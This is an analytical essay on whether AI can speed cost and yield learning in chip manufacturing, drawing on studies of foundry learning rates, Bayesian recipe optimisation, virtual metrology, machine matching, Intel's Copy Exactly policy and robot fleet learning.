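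Chip factories learn largely through experiments, but yields also vary for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Engineers can mistake this noise for an improvement, or miss a real one. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) examined detailed yield data from five plants and argued that plants with less noise can learn more effectively.

Suppose that yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers need about 63 wafers with the old setting and 63 with the new one. For a 1-point improvement, they need about 1,570 of each. If AI could account for enough of the variation to halve the unexplained standard deviation, about 390 of each would be enough. That is still hundreds of wafers, each of which takes months to process.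 As a process matures and the remaining improvements get smaller, the number of wafers needed to detect them rises again.

Chip makers have also used computers in this work for decades. In the National Academies' workshop report *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery links significant advances in chip design and manufacturing to the industry's own use of computing. Past learning rates therefore already include some help from better software. To raise those rates, AI would have to contribute more than earlier software did.

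### Learning in foundries

Most of this evidence comes from memory chips made decades ago, but the logic dies in AI chips come from foundries. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on foundries.

Goldberg and colleagues used an industry survey in which fabless firms reported what they paid for wafers, how many they bought and which country the foundry was in. The data contain 17,089 quarterly responses from 2004 to 2019 and cover about a fifth of the wafers that fabless firms bought worldwide. Like Irwin and Klenow, they inferred costs from prices with a model of competition. They also adjusted for wages, the complexity of the chips and lasting differences between countries, such as steady subsidies.

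The result depended heavily on whose experience they counted.

| Experience that counts | Estimated learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Prices for 90-nanometre wafers help explain the differences. Taiwan and Japan introduced the technology at high prices, which then fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell only slowly. If foundries learned only from their own production, this slow decline would suggest that China's foundries learned very little. If foundries also learned from foreign producers, China's started with much of the learning already done. Goldberg and colleagues saw the same pattern in other technologies and in other countries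 that entered late.

In their preferred model, which includes all three kinds of experience, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign wafer made with the same technology. A wafer it makes with a different technology counts for a little under a fifth as much as one it makes with the same technology. Economists call this an economy of scope, because a firm that makes a wider range of products learns more about each. As with DRAM, total foreign output is so much larger than a foundry's own that it probably contributes more to the foundry's experience.

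The survey records only the foundry's country, so Goldberg and colleagues treated each country as a single firm. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but it counts anything two foundries in the same country learn from each other as learning within one firm. It also makes the ratio of seven to one hard to compare with Irwin and Klenow's three to one.

The estimate of learning across borders rests largely on the low prices of late entrants, which could have other causes. Governments may have subsidised new foundries until they became competitive, and Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out. Some of the effect may come from better equipment. If ASML improves a machine while working with TSMC and then sells it to other foundries, their costs fall too. Customers can also carry knowledge between foundries, as can engineers who change jobs. Goldberg and colleagues stress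 that none of this is automatic, because firms can refuse to share their technology.

The 22% for foundries and the 20% for DRAM measure different things, because DRAM prices are per chip and the foundry survey gives prices per wafer. If a foundry's yield rises and its wafer price stays the same, customers get more working chips for their money, but the estimated learning rate doesn't change. Contracts can limit this effect by making the foundry share the risk. For example, one agreement between TSMC and the chip company Integrated Device Technology required a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. Even so, the fall in cost per working chip may be larger than 22% per doubling.

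### From one process node to the next

New process nodes account for much of the long-run fall in the cost of computing, but learning studies mostly leave them out. Irwin and Klenow fitted a separate curve to each generation of DRAM, and Goldberg and colleagues gave each foundry technology its own baseline cost. Their learning rates describe how fast costs fall once a process is in production, but don't explain why the next process is better.

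If new nodes arrived no sooner than before, faster yield learning, like faster design, would bring a one-time gain without raising the long-run rate of improvement. For example, if AI helped each node's yields mature in six months instead of a year, buyers would get each node's full savings six months earlier.

Carry-over of experience between generations of chips would make the gain from AI larger, but the gain would not keep growing with each generation. Suppose AI had the same effect as doubling a firm's experience with every generation. On Siebert's 2010 estimates, the extra experience with the current generation would cut cost by 20.9% and the extra experience with the previous one would cut it by a further 12.7%, for a total of 31%. Each later generation would also cost 31% less than it would have without AI. Irwin and Klenow similarly concluded that, for economic growth in general,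 fast learning within each generation strengthens the case that learning drives growth, but weak carry-over between generations undermines it.

Faster yield learning could still have a growth effect if it shortened the time between nodes. Hatch and Mowery's finding about scarce engineers suggests how this might happen. If AI reduced the time engineers spend fixing a new process, they could start work on the next one earlier. That would help only if engineering time were delaying the next node, but the delay could instead come from machines or materials not yet developed. The learning studies can't settle this because their records end in 1996 for DRAM and 2019 for foundries, before today's AI systems existed.

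## AI in process development and factory control

If a shortage of engineering time slows both yield learning and the introduction of new nodes, AI could help engineers learn more from each experiment on a wafer. Engineers use AI to develop new manufacturing steps in the laboratory and to keep established steps within tolerance in the factory.

### Developing one step

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, nearly half of which involve complex plasma processes. A plasma is a gas of charged particles that can etch material away or help to deposit it. To develop one of these steps, engineers choose a recipe, which is a set of values for gas flows, pressure, power, temperature and sometimes time. They process a wafer, measure the result, change the recipe and try again. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) puts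 the cost of one trial at more than $1,000. Engineers therefore test only about a hundred recipes out of what may be many trillions.

Trials are also slow. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a talk by an executive of the equipment maker Lam Research, allows half a day for each laboratory trial. For deep, narrow holes, electron microscopy adds 12 to 120 hours to each cycle of work. With so few results to learn from, an ordinary machine-learning model tends to memorise them and predict the outcomes of new recipes badly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* calls this "the little data problem".

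Bayesian optimisation is a method for searching with few, expensive trials. It starts with a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. For any untried recipe x, the model gives a predicted quality μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near past trials and large far from them. A second formula then scores the candidates. One common version is

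score(x) = μ(x) + k·σ(x)

where k sets how much the search favours the unknown. The engineers run the recipe with the highest score, add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat.

Suppose recipe A has a predicted quality of 80 with an uncertainty of 2, and recipe B has 75 with an uncertainty of 10. If k is 1, A scores 82 and B scores 85, so the algorithm tries B, which is probably worse but could turn out much better. If B turns out worse than predicted, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and the algorithm tries others. Conventional experimental designs fix every trial in advance, and a standard one needs more than 50 experiments for seven settings, according to *Leveraging Bayesian Optimization Software for Atomic Layer Deposition*.

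### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik's team at Lam set up a contest between engineers and three versions of Bayesian optimisation. Real wafers would have been too expensive and too variable, so the team built a simulator of a plasma etching a deep, narrow hole through silicon dioxide and calibrated it with existing data. For each recipe, a player chose 11 settings and received a picture of the hole's cross-section and six measurements, including the etch rate and the width of the hole at its top. All six measurements had to meet their targets, and a recipe picked at random had a 0.003% chance of doing so.

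Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 to run the machine. The winner was the player who reached the target at the lowest total cost.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. All of them made quick progress at first, then struggled to get the six measurements right at the same time. The best engineer spent $105,000 to finish.

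The algorithms did badly. They had no information about plasmas, so each began with 32 recipes scattered across the whole range and then chose one recipe at a time. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run whose cost reached $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

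The researchers then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range for each setting. When the engineer handed over very early, fewer than half of the runs beat the engineer working alone. At the best hand-over point, the median cost with the best algorithm was $52,000, including what the engineer had already spent. Handing over later raised the cost again, because the engineer was paying for fine-tuning that the algorithm did better.

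The rules of the contest made the algorithms look somewhat worse than they were. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, at $1,250 per recipe, while the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each. The combined approach also owed much to the engineer's narrower ranges, which raised the chance that a random recipe would succeed about ninetyfold, to 0.27%. The saving depended on which engineer and algorithm worked together. Kanarik and colleagues could not know the best hand-over point in advance, and a laboratory would need to know it to count on halving its costs.

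### Trials on real wafers

Lam Research announced in 2023 that it was building the study's lessons into its own development work (*AI for IC process technology development*, 2023). Other groups have since published results from real machines.

Moriya's *Plasma process optimization using machine learning* describes a contest at Tokyo Electron, another equipment maker. An engineer and an algorithm separately tried to deposit a film of even thickness, measured at 49 points on each wafer. After five trials, the algorithm had achieved consistent results and the engineer had not. One engineer's five trials don't show much about engineers in general.

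*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough test on production wafers. Some of the researchers work for ASMPT, an equipment maker. The task was to cut finished wafers into dies with three laser passes, which had 11 settings in total. The algorithm first used quick optical checks to find recipes that didn't crack or chip the dies. Technicians began the slow strength tests only after that, because these involve breaking ten or more dies for each side of the chip.

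| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Cutting lines with chipped edges | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock recipe | 3.70 | 50% | No |
| Stock recipe, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | 1% | Yes |
| Best recipe tested during the automated search | 2.81 | 2% | Yes |
| Recipe that the final model predicted to be best | 3.25 | 10% | Yes |
| Predicted recipe, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | 5% | Yes |

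The algorithm's predicted recipe was 8% faster than the engineer's but caused more chipping. After an engineer refined it, it was 34% faster. Tests on 15 dies per side found no clear difference in strength. But the refined recipe combined an automated search with an engineer's work, so some of the 34% may reflect the extra effort.

The automated search took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The method saved expert labour because a technician could run it, but it did not save time.

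An algorithm can do well on its own when it has fewer settings to search. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an automated laboratory that grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, by adjusting four settings. After seven preliminary runs, Bayesian optimisation chose the next 59 recipes. The best film reached 182 milli-electronvolts on an optical measure of quality where lower is better, compared with a previous record of 280 for films made by the same method. Lam's contest involved 11 settings, which give far more combinations to search. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) likewise found that Bayesian optimisation without human help could not produce a correct recipe, and reports that its own method needed less effort than Lam's combined approach.

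The algorithms of 2023 were weakest at the start of the search, where engineers rely on what they know about plasmas. Language models have learned much of what is published about plasmas and might now guide that stage. They can fluently draft a whole sequence of manufacturing steps, according to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), but they include steps that the available machines can't carry out or that expose the chip to more heat than it can tolerate. The paper proposes pairing the language model with software that checks every step against the rules of the process. Researchers have also begun to test such models as experimenters. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) describes a test in which they tuned a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in extremely thin layers. A real reactor would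 also have noise and drift, which a simulation can leave out.

Simulation can also replace some trials. By Gottscho's figures, one simulated etch costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes. A neural network trained on about 240,000 of these simulations can imitate the simulator in about a thousandth of a second. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* predicts that physical experiments will become occasional checks on simulated ones. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*, from October 2026, promotes a similar approach for finding systematic causes of failure in memory chips with fewer test wafers. Lam sells simulation software, so it has an interest in promoting this approach. Kanarik and colleagues were more cautious. They expected engineers to keep needing fresh data from real wafers in the last stage of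 development, because the settings interact in complicated ways close to the target.

As with faster yield learning, halving the number of trials per step would raise the long-run rate of improvement only if it brought new nodes into production sooner. Engineers develop many steps side by side, and a node can't enter production until every step is ready and all of them work together. AI would therefore have to speed up the slowest steps and the work of getting all the steps to function together.

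### Estimating what nobody measured

Once a process is in production, factories measure only a fraction of their wafers, because measurement takes time and expensive equipment. Virtual metrology estimates the missing measurements from readings that the processing machine records anyway, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. Engineers train a model on wafers with both readings and measurements, then apply it to the rest.

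SK hynix (2023) announced that it had been using such a system in mass production since December 2022. Gauss Labs, in which SK hynix had invested, supplied the system. It predicts the thickness and refractive index of thin films, and SK hynix connected it to the software that adjusts the deposition machines. The company said this cut process variability by 21.5% on average. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*, the reduction later reached about 29%, after more than 50 million virtual wafer measurements.

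SK hynix said that yield also improved, but did not say by how much. The gain depends on how many wafers were failing because of that step. If errors in film thickness follow a bell curve, and a wafer fails when its thickness is more than two standard deviations from the target, 4.6% of wafers fail. Cutting the standard deviation by 29% would lower that to about 0.5%. If the tolerance was already three standard deviations, the same cut would lower failures from 0.27% to almost zero, which would hardly change the yield. In both cases, further cuts in variability would add little to yield because so few wafers would still be failing.

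The company's results give little information about how accurate the predictions are. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. The team, which included Samsung engineers, predicted the dimensions of etched features in two sets of real data, one with 899 wafers and the other with 5,798. They trained their models on the oldest quarter of the wafers and kept the newest 60% for a final test. Their main score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

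Four models that stayed fixed after training scored between −0.66 and 0.04 on the newest wafers, so most of them were worse than guessing. Parts age, and engineers service the machines and adjust the process, so the relationship between sensor readings and results changes. Choi and colleagues' model uses a simple fixed formula with two small corrections that it updates after every wafer. It scored 0.96 on the smaller set and 0.21 on the larger one.

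The score of 0.96 makes the model look more accurate than it is. Feature sizes varied more than five times as much in the final test as in an earlier test on the same machines, so the model could get most of its score by tracking large shifts. In the earlier test it scored only 0.19, even though its typical error was smaller. Choi and colleagues also gave the model the true measurement immediately after each prediction. A factory that measures only some of its wafers could not correct the model as often.

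Introducing a new product can also make an existing model less accurate. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) describes an etching line where the model's average error rose from 10 to 44 after such a change. To avoid rebuilding the model each time, the researchers tested TabPFN-3.5, a general-purpose model trained on large numbers of artificial tables. For each process, engineers only have to give it past sensor readings with the measured results.

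In a test on 3,622 samples, TabPFN-3.5 had a lower average error than all eight competitors under each of six production conditions. Its error ranged from 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the measured values. Always guessing the average would give about 80% if those values followed a bell curve, so the model was very useful in the easiest case but only slightly better than guessing the average in the hardest. Li and colleagues mixed early and late wafers in their test, so the results don't show how the model performs under drift. They also found that the model still needs many real measurements. For one diffusion process, its error with 222 reference samples was half its error with a typical set of 30.

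### Adjusting the machine after each batch

Factories use measurements, real or virtual, to correct their machines. In run-to-run control, software changes the recipe after each batch to compensate for drift. Suppose that a film's thickness is y = a + b·t, where t is the deposition time, b is the growth per second and a is an offset that changes as the machine ages. After each batch the controller updates its estimate of the offset:

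new estimate = λ × (y − b·t) + (1 − λ) × old estimate

It then picks the time that should hit the target. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it reacts to the latest result.

If the target is 100 nanometres and the film grows by 1 nanometre per second, the machine starts with a run of 100 seconds. If the offset then jumps from 0 to 2 nanometres, the next film is 102 nanometres thick. With λ at 0.5, the controller raises its estimate of the offset to 1 and shortens the next run to 99 seconds, which gives 101 nanometres. The run after that takes 98.5 seconds and gives 100.5 nanometres. The error halves after each measured batch. A higher λ would correct the error sooner but would also make the controller react more to random noise.

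*The Evolution of AI Applications for Process Control* (Holt, 2025) counts run-to-run control among the methods that chip factories have used for over 25 years, so past rates of improvement already include much of its benefit. Virtual metrology adds an estimate for every wafer. If a factory measured only one batch in ten, the correction in the example would take ten times as many batches, and most of the films made in the meantime would be too thick.

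The 21.5% reduction at SK hynix came from this combination of virtual metrology and automatic control. But a wrong estimate goes straight into the machine's settings. If a sensor drifts while the film stays the same, the controller will adjust a machine that was working well. Fixed models like those in Choi and colleagues' test could do real damage in that role, so factories still need regular physical measurements to catch errors.

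### Sorting defects and correcting masks

Inspection machines scan wafers for possible defects, and electron microscopes take close-up pictures of some of them. Image-recognition software can sort the pictures by type of defect, such as stray particles, scratches and broken lines, a job people otherwise do by eye. The type of defect often points to the machine that caused it, so quicker sorting means a faulty machine ruins fewer wafers before somebody repairs it.

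A high accuracy figure for such software can be misleading, because harmful defects may be rare among the spots that inspection picks out. Suppose that 1% of the spots are harmful, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of the harmful spots and 95% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 spots, it will find 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also raise 495 false alarms. Only 16% of its warnings will be right, and engineers will have to check the false ones too. To save engineering time, the software has to be very good at recognising harmless spots.

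AI can be used more freely in computational lithography, the calculation of mask patterns. The features on an advanced chip are so small that light blurs them, and the printed shapes differ from those on the mask. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask pattern, a technique called optical proximity correction. Software simulates how the pattern will print, moves its edges, and repeats this until the result is close enough to the intended design.

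The software also needs a recipe for each process node and layer. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes how engineers add local rules whenever they find hotspots, places where the pattern is likely to print badly. Fixing one hotspot can leave another as the worst, and later changes to the whole recipe can undo a local rule. The VPEvolve system gives a language model process manuals, layout analysis tools and access to commercial correction software, so that it can propose changes and test them. These trials are computations, so the system avoids the little data problem that holds back work on etching. *VPEvolve* reports results on a benchmark, however, and factories would still have to print wafers to confirm that a corrected mask works.

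The calculation has become much faster, mostly for reasons other than AI. In 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho, Nvidia's lithography software, into production. Nvidia reported that running the calculation on graphics processors made it 45 to 60 times faster, and that generative AI doubled the speed again. This can shorten the preparation of a set of masks by days or weeks, but the wafers still need months of processing.

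### Whether recent processes have matured faster

If AI had already sped up yield learning, defect density should have fallen faster on recent nodes than on earlier ones. TSMC's public comparisons suggest that it fell faster. In 2025 the company said its 2-nanometre process had a lower defect density than its 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes had at the same stage before mass production.

This is hard to credit to AI. TSMC had already said in 2020, before the recent language models and before SK hynix's system went into production, that its 5-nanometre process had fewer defects than the 7-nanometre one at the same stage. One likely reason was the wider use of EUV light, which can print in one exposure a layer that used to need several, leaving fewer steps where something can go wrong. Large early orders, many of them for AI chips, also give a foundry more wafers to learn from. And a process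 that starts with fewer defects does not necessarily improve faster afterwards.

A fairer test would introduce an AI tool on some machines or production lines before others and compare how quickly their yields rose. The laser-cutting study came close to this for one step, but SK hynix reported only an average reduction in variability. Neither measured how long a whole process took to reach a mature yield.

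A tool that works well on one step of a manufacturing process is worth little until engineers can extend it to hundreds of others. Suppose a process has 500 steps and each one leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed. The final yield is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or 61%. Making one step perfect would raise the yield by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the losses at every step would raise it to 78%, and each working chip would cost 22% less. The labour of building and maintaining a separate model for every step is therefore a serious obstacle. Avoiding that labour is the main attraction of a general-purpose model like the one that Li and colleagues tested, even where its predictions are only slightly better than those of competing models.

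## Sharing experience between machines, factories and firms

A large chip factory runs many copies of the same machine, and a large chipmaker runs several factories. If a lesson learned on one machine could reach all the others at once, engineers would not have to relearn it on each one. Firms could also gain by sharing with each other, since DRAM makers historically learned about three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip a rival made. AI could make sharing easier, because a computer can copy what one model has learned directly into another.

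### Data, settings and weights

Raw data, such as sensor readings and wafer measurements, is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipient can analyse it in any way. But it also reveals the most about the owner's process, and is of little use to someone who doesn't know which machine, product and recipe it came from. Process settings are compact and ready to use, but they come with no explanation, so a factory with slightly different machines can't tell how to adjust them.

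A trained model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They store what the model learned without the data itself, but they work only in a model with the same design and the same kinds of input.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks weights give AI a great advantage over people. As Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explained, thousands of identical copies of a model can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes:

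new weights = old weights + average of the copies' changes

This works because each weight has the same function in every copy. If the copies start identical and each takes one training step on an equal amount of data, the average of their changes is exactly the change a single model would make in one step on all the data. If they train separately for a long time, their weights drift apart and averaging becomes less reliable.

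People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. One person's connection strengths would be meaningless in another's head, so people have to teach by explaining and demonstrating. Hinton compares this to an analogue computer that learns by imitating the outputs of an older one, which is "a slow and painful process". The abstract of a 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, says that digital models are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". That describes how much information can pass between copies, but how much it helps depends on whether what one copy learned is also true of the other copies' machines.

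However, factories already have ways to compensate for the limits of human memory. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied records from a car assembly plant and found that most of the knowledge the plant gained was kept in its procedures and equipment, not by its workers, even though much of it came through them. When a second shift started weeks after the first, it had about as few defects as the first almost from the beginning. Managers used records of what went wrong to keep improving the procedures and equipment.

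AI should be compared with an organisation that already writes down its lessons and builds them into its machines. AI could still do this faster and in more detail, especially for lessons that are hard to put into words, such as how a hundred sensor readings together predict the depth of a hole.

### Machines that are only nominally identical

Pooling experience works best when the machines are alike, but in chip factories even machines of the same model differ. Semiconductor Digest's *Instrumented wafers enable etch chamber matching* (2008) describes six etching chambers at Qimonda, a memory maker. All six passed every routine check, but during a week of production they etched lines of different widths. The differences were acceptable for the 80-nanometre process then in use but would have been too large for smaller features.

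Engineers ran wafers with 62 built-in temperature sensors through the chambers. Each cooling unit served two chambers, and the average temperatures fell into groups by unit. One unit's coolant was 70% glycol and 30% water instead of half and half. Correcting the mix made temperature and line width more even across each wafer. They used other test wafers to measure the electrical effect of the plasma at the wafer surface. This effect accounted for 92% of the variation in average line width between chambers, although there were at most six chambers to compare.

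An AI system that pooled only the recipes and line widths from these chambers could not have found the coolant problem. It might have wrongly attributed the problem to the recipe and applied that conclusion to every other chamber. For pooling to work, factories have to measure outcomes and record enough about each machine to trace those outcomes to their causes.

The machines used for the same step are often different models. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja, Jandial and colleagues, 2025) notes that they can come from different makers, have different upgrades and age differently because they have run different recipes. In one of its examples from a single sensor, the readings from seven machines clustered together, those from three others formed a second cluster, and those from a few machines didn't cluster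 with any others.

Suppose a film grows by 1.0 nanometre per second in one chamber and 1.1 in another. A model that averages the two will use a rate of 1.05, which gives a time of 95.2 seconds for a 100-nanometre film. The first chamber will then produce a film of 95.2 nanometres and the second a film of 104.8. Both films will be the wrong thickness, although each chamber's own records would have given the right time for that chamber.

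But pooling can help when a machine's own records are short and noisy, even if the machines differ a little. Suppose engineers want to know how far a machine's films typically are from the target thickness, and single measurements vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 nanometres. They can use that machine's wafers alone or take the average over ten machines. In the table, the true errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 nanometres across similar machines and 2 nanometres across dissimilar ones.

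| Wafers measured on each machine | Typical error, own wafers only | Average of ten similar machines | Average of ten dissimilar machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 nm | 0.6 nm | 1.9 nm |
| 100 | 0.2 nm | 0.5 nm | 1.9 nm |

Pooling the similar machines cuts the error by over 40% when each has four wafers, but more than doubles it when each has a hundred. A good method would therefore rely on the pooled average at first and give more weight to the machine's own record as measurements accumulated. Pooling would help most with new machines and new processes, and would help less as they matured.

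Pooling can also shorten experiments. With the noise assumed earlier, engineers need about 1,570 wafers for each setting to detect a 1-point improvement in yield. Five equal factories could process those wafers in a fifth of the time one would take. Each factory would need to test both settings, so that differences between factories aren't mistaken for effects of the setting.

### Moving a model to another machine

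Transfer learning adapts a model trained in one setting for use in another. *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (Gentner and Stusto, 2023) tested it on two types of etching machine that ran the same recipe. The older type had 35 active sensors and records of about 10,000 wafers, and the newer type had 55 sensors and records of about 6,000. Because the sensors differed, a model for the older type could not process data from the newer one.

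Gentner and Stusto trained a neural network to convert the newer machine's readings into those the older machine would have produced. The older machine's model could then predict layer thickness on the newer machine with an average error of 0.131 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.128 for a model built for the newer machine.

This was a good result for two such different machines, but it didn't show that transfer reduces the number of measurements a new machine needs. The researchers trained the translator on thousands of wafers from the new machine, and began by pairing wafers of similar measured thickness from the two machines. A factory with that much data could build a new model instead. Transfer would be more useful when the new machine has hardly any measurements. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) mentions a method by Kim and colleagues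 that adapts to new etching chambers without labelled data from them, but it only has to detect when an etch is finished, which is a narrower task than predicting the result.

*Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) reports that researchers often train a separate model for each chamber or product, which limits how well each model works for other chambers or products.

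A successful transfer doesn't last forever either. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Tool Matching Getting Tougher Across Test & Metrology*, engineers have to match machines again after maintenance or replacing parts, and whenever a new product arrives. For advanced processes, they may do it every day, shift or batch. Choi and colleagues list drift and differences between machines among the main obstacles to predicting wafer measurements. A shared model would therefore need a steady supply of new measurements from every machine that used it.

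### "Copy Exactly"

Intel took the opposite approach and made its factories alike. In the 1980s it had about six large plants that were supposed to run the same technology. But in *Copy Exactly*, former Intel chairman Craig Barrett (2009) recalled that each plant manager chose different equipment and recipes, and that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". Barrett, who ran manufacturing at the time, told 21 senior managers that every factory would now use the same equipment and recipes, and made clear that they could not outvote him.

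Under the policy, called "Copy Exactly", a new factory had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in the pipes. Engineers could still propose improvements, but all sites had to adopt them at about the same time.

Before Intel adopted its Copy Exactly policy, each of its factories largely repeated the same learning curve. With the 0.8-micron process, Intel took about a year to match yields between sites. With the 0.5-micron process, the first under the policy, two new factories matched the development line's yields from the start, and all three then improved together. The processes differed in other ways too, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

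Uniformity also made faults easier to trace. When a subtle problem appeared in the metal wiring, engineers had only a few differences between sites to check, and within a week they found a typing error in a recipe. Exact copies could still give different results, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that Intel eventually traced some of this variation to environmental conditions such as humidity.

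The disadvantage of identical factories is that if every site runs the same recipe, nobody finds out whether a different one works better. Barrett says the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to adjust their own machines to get the best local result. A company with five matched factories could still test alternatives by having each one try a different change, then copying the successful changes to all five. AI could help plan these experiments, but it could also make strict copying less necessary if models learned to correct for the differences between machines.

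### Fleets of robots

Robots provide the best evidence that machines can improve by pooling experience. In 2016 Google researchers had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts in two months, and the researchers trained one neural network on all the attempts.

In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined data from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. A model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratories' own methods where those laboratories had little data. For robots that already had plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on that robot alone, although a much larger model did better. Both results fit the pattern in the table above, in which data from other machines helps most when a machine has little of its own.

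More recent systems learn from robots while the robots work. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a model trained partly on its robots' own attempts got through some of the hardest tasks more than twice as fast. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, point out that this system alternated between collecting data and training, which makes it slow to adapt. They instead updated one model continually while 16 two-armed robots used it. The robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, some of which took three to five minutes. The shared model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. It learned partly from people stepping in to correct the robots.

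*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of up to 96 robots. People first taught the robots by demonstration and correction. After that, the robots learned only from one another's actions, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the system took about three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done next.

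In a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which cut failures from 25 to 2 over 120 trials. Final success rates on all five tasks were between 93.3% and 99.2%. The researchers ran these tests on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the lessons carried over to other robots of the same kind.

Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The results therefore don't show that 96 robots learn more per attempt than one robot would. The advantage is that 96 robots can collect as much data in an hour as one robot could in four days. Breakdowns also do little to slow a fleet. In the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults.

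Chip factories can't learn nearly as quickly as robots. A robot on a four-minute task could produce up to 15 results an hour, and anyone watching can see whether it succeeded. A wafer takes months to finish, and when a chip fails, the cause could be in any of several hundred steps. Individual steps are more like the robot's task, because factories can measure film thickness or hole depth soon after processing. Pooled learning is therefore likely to improve single steps long before it improves the yield of a whole process.

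### What complete sharing would be worth

Irwin and Klenow's estimates for DRAM give a rough idea of what complete sharing between firms would be worth. Suppose there are five firms with the same cumulative output, Q, and that each learns one-third as much from a rival's chip as from its own. Each firm's effective experience is then

Q + 4 × Q/3 = 2.33 Q

If the firms shared everything and every rival's chip counted as much as a firm's own, this would rise to 5Q, which is 2.14 times as much, or about 1.1 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, cost would fall by 22%, since 0.8^1.1 is about 0.78.

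The saving happens only once. Under Wright's law, multiplying experience by a constant k gives

c = c1·(k·Q)^(−b) = k^(−b) × c1·Q^(−b)

so cost is lower by the same percentage in every later year but, with output growing by 40% a year, still falls by 10% a year. The gain equals a head start of about two and a quarter years.

While sharing spreads, AI can seem to have permanently raised the rate of improvement. If effective experience rose by the extra 2.14 times gradually over five years, cost would fall by nearly 15% a year during that period, then go back to falling by 10% a year.

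A lasting acceleration would still require faster growth in output or a higher learning rate. If pooled data raised the learning rate from 20% to 25%, cost would fall by 13% a year instead of 10% while the higher rate lasted. But the robot studies don't show a higher learning rate, because their larger fleets simply had more experience to learn from.

The savings from sharing are also limited, however many firms take part. If a rival's chip already adds one-third as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, counting every rival's chip in full can at most triple the firm's effective experience, which would lower cost by 30%. Sharing within a firm might save more. Irwin and Klenow's formula assumes that a company's factories already share everything, but Intel's history shows that this isn't always true. If four equal factories that had learned nothing from one another began to share completely,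 cost would fall by 36%, though this too would be a one-time saving.

Real firms aren't equal, and this affects who gains. The next table uses the same assumptions for firms of different sizes.

| Firm's share of all chips made so far | Effective experience before sharing, as a share of the industry total | After complete sharing | Fall in the firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 100% | 28% |
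| 20% (one of five equal firms) | 47% | 100% | 22% |
| 70% | 80% | 100% | 7% |

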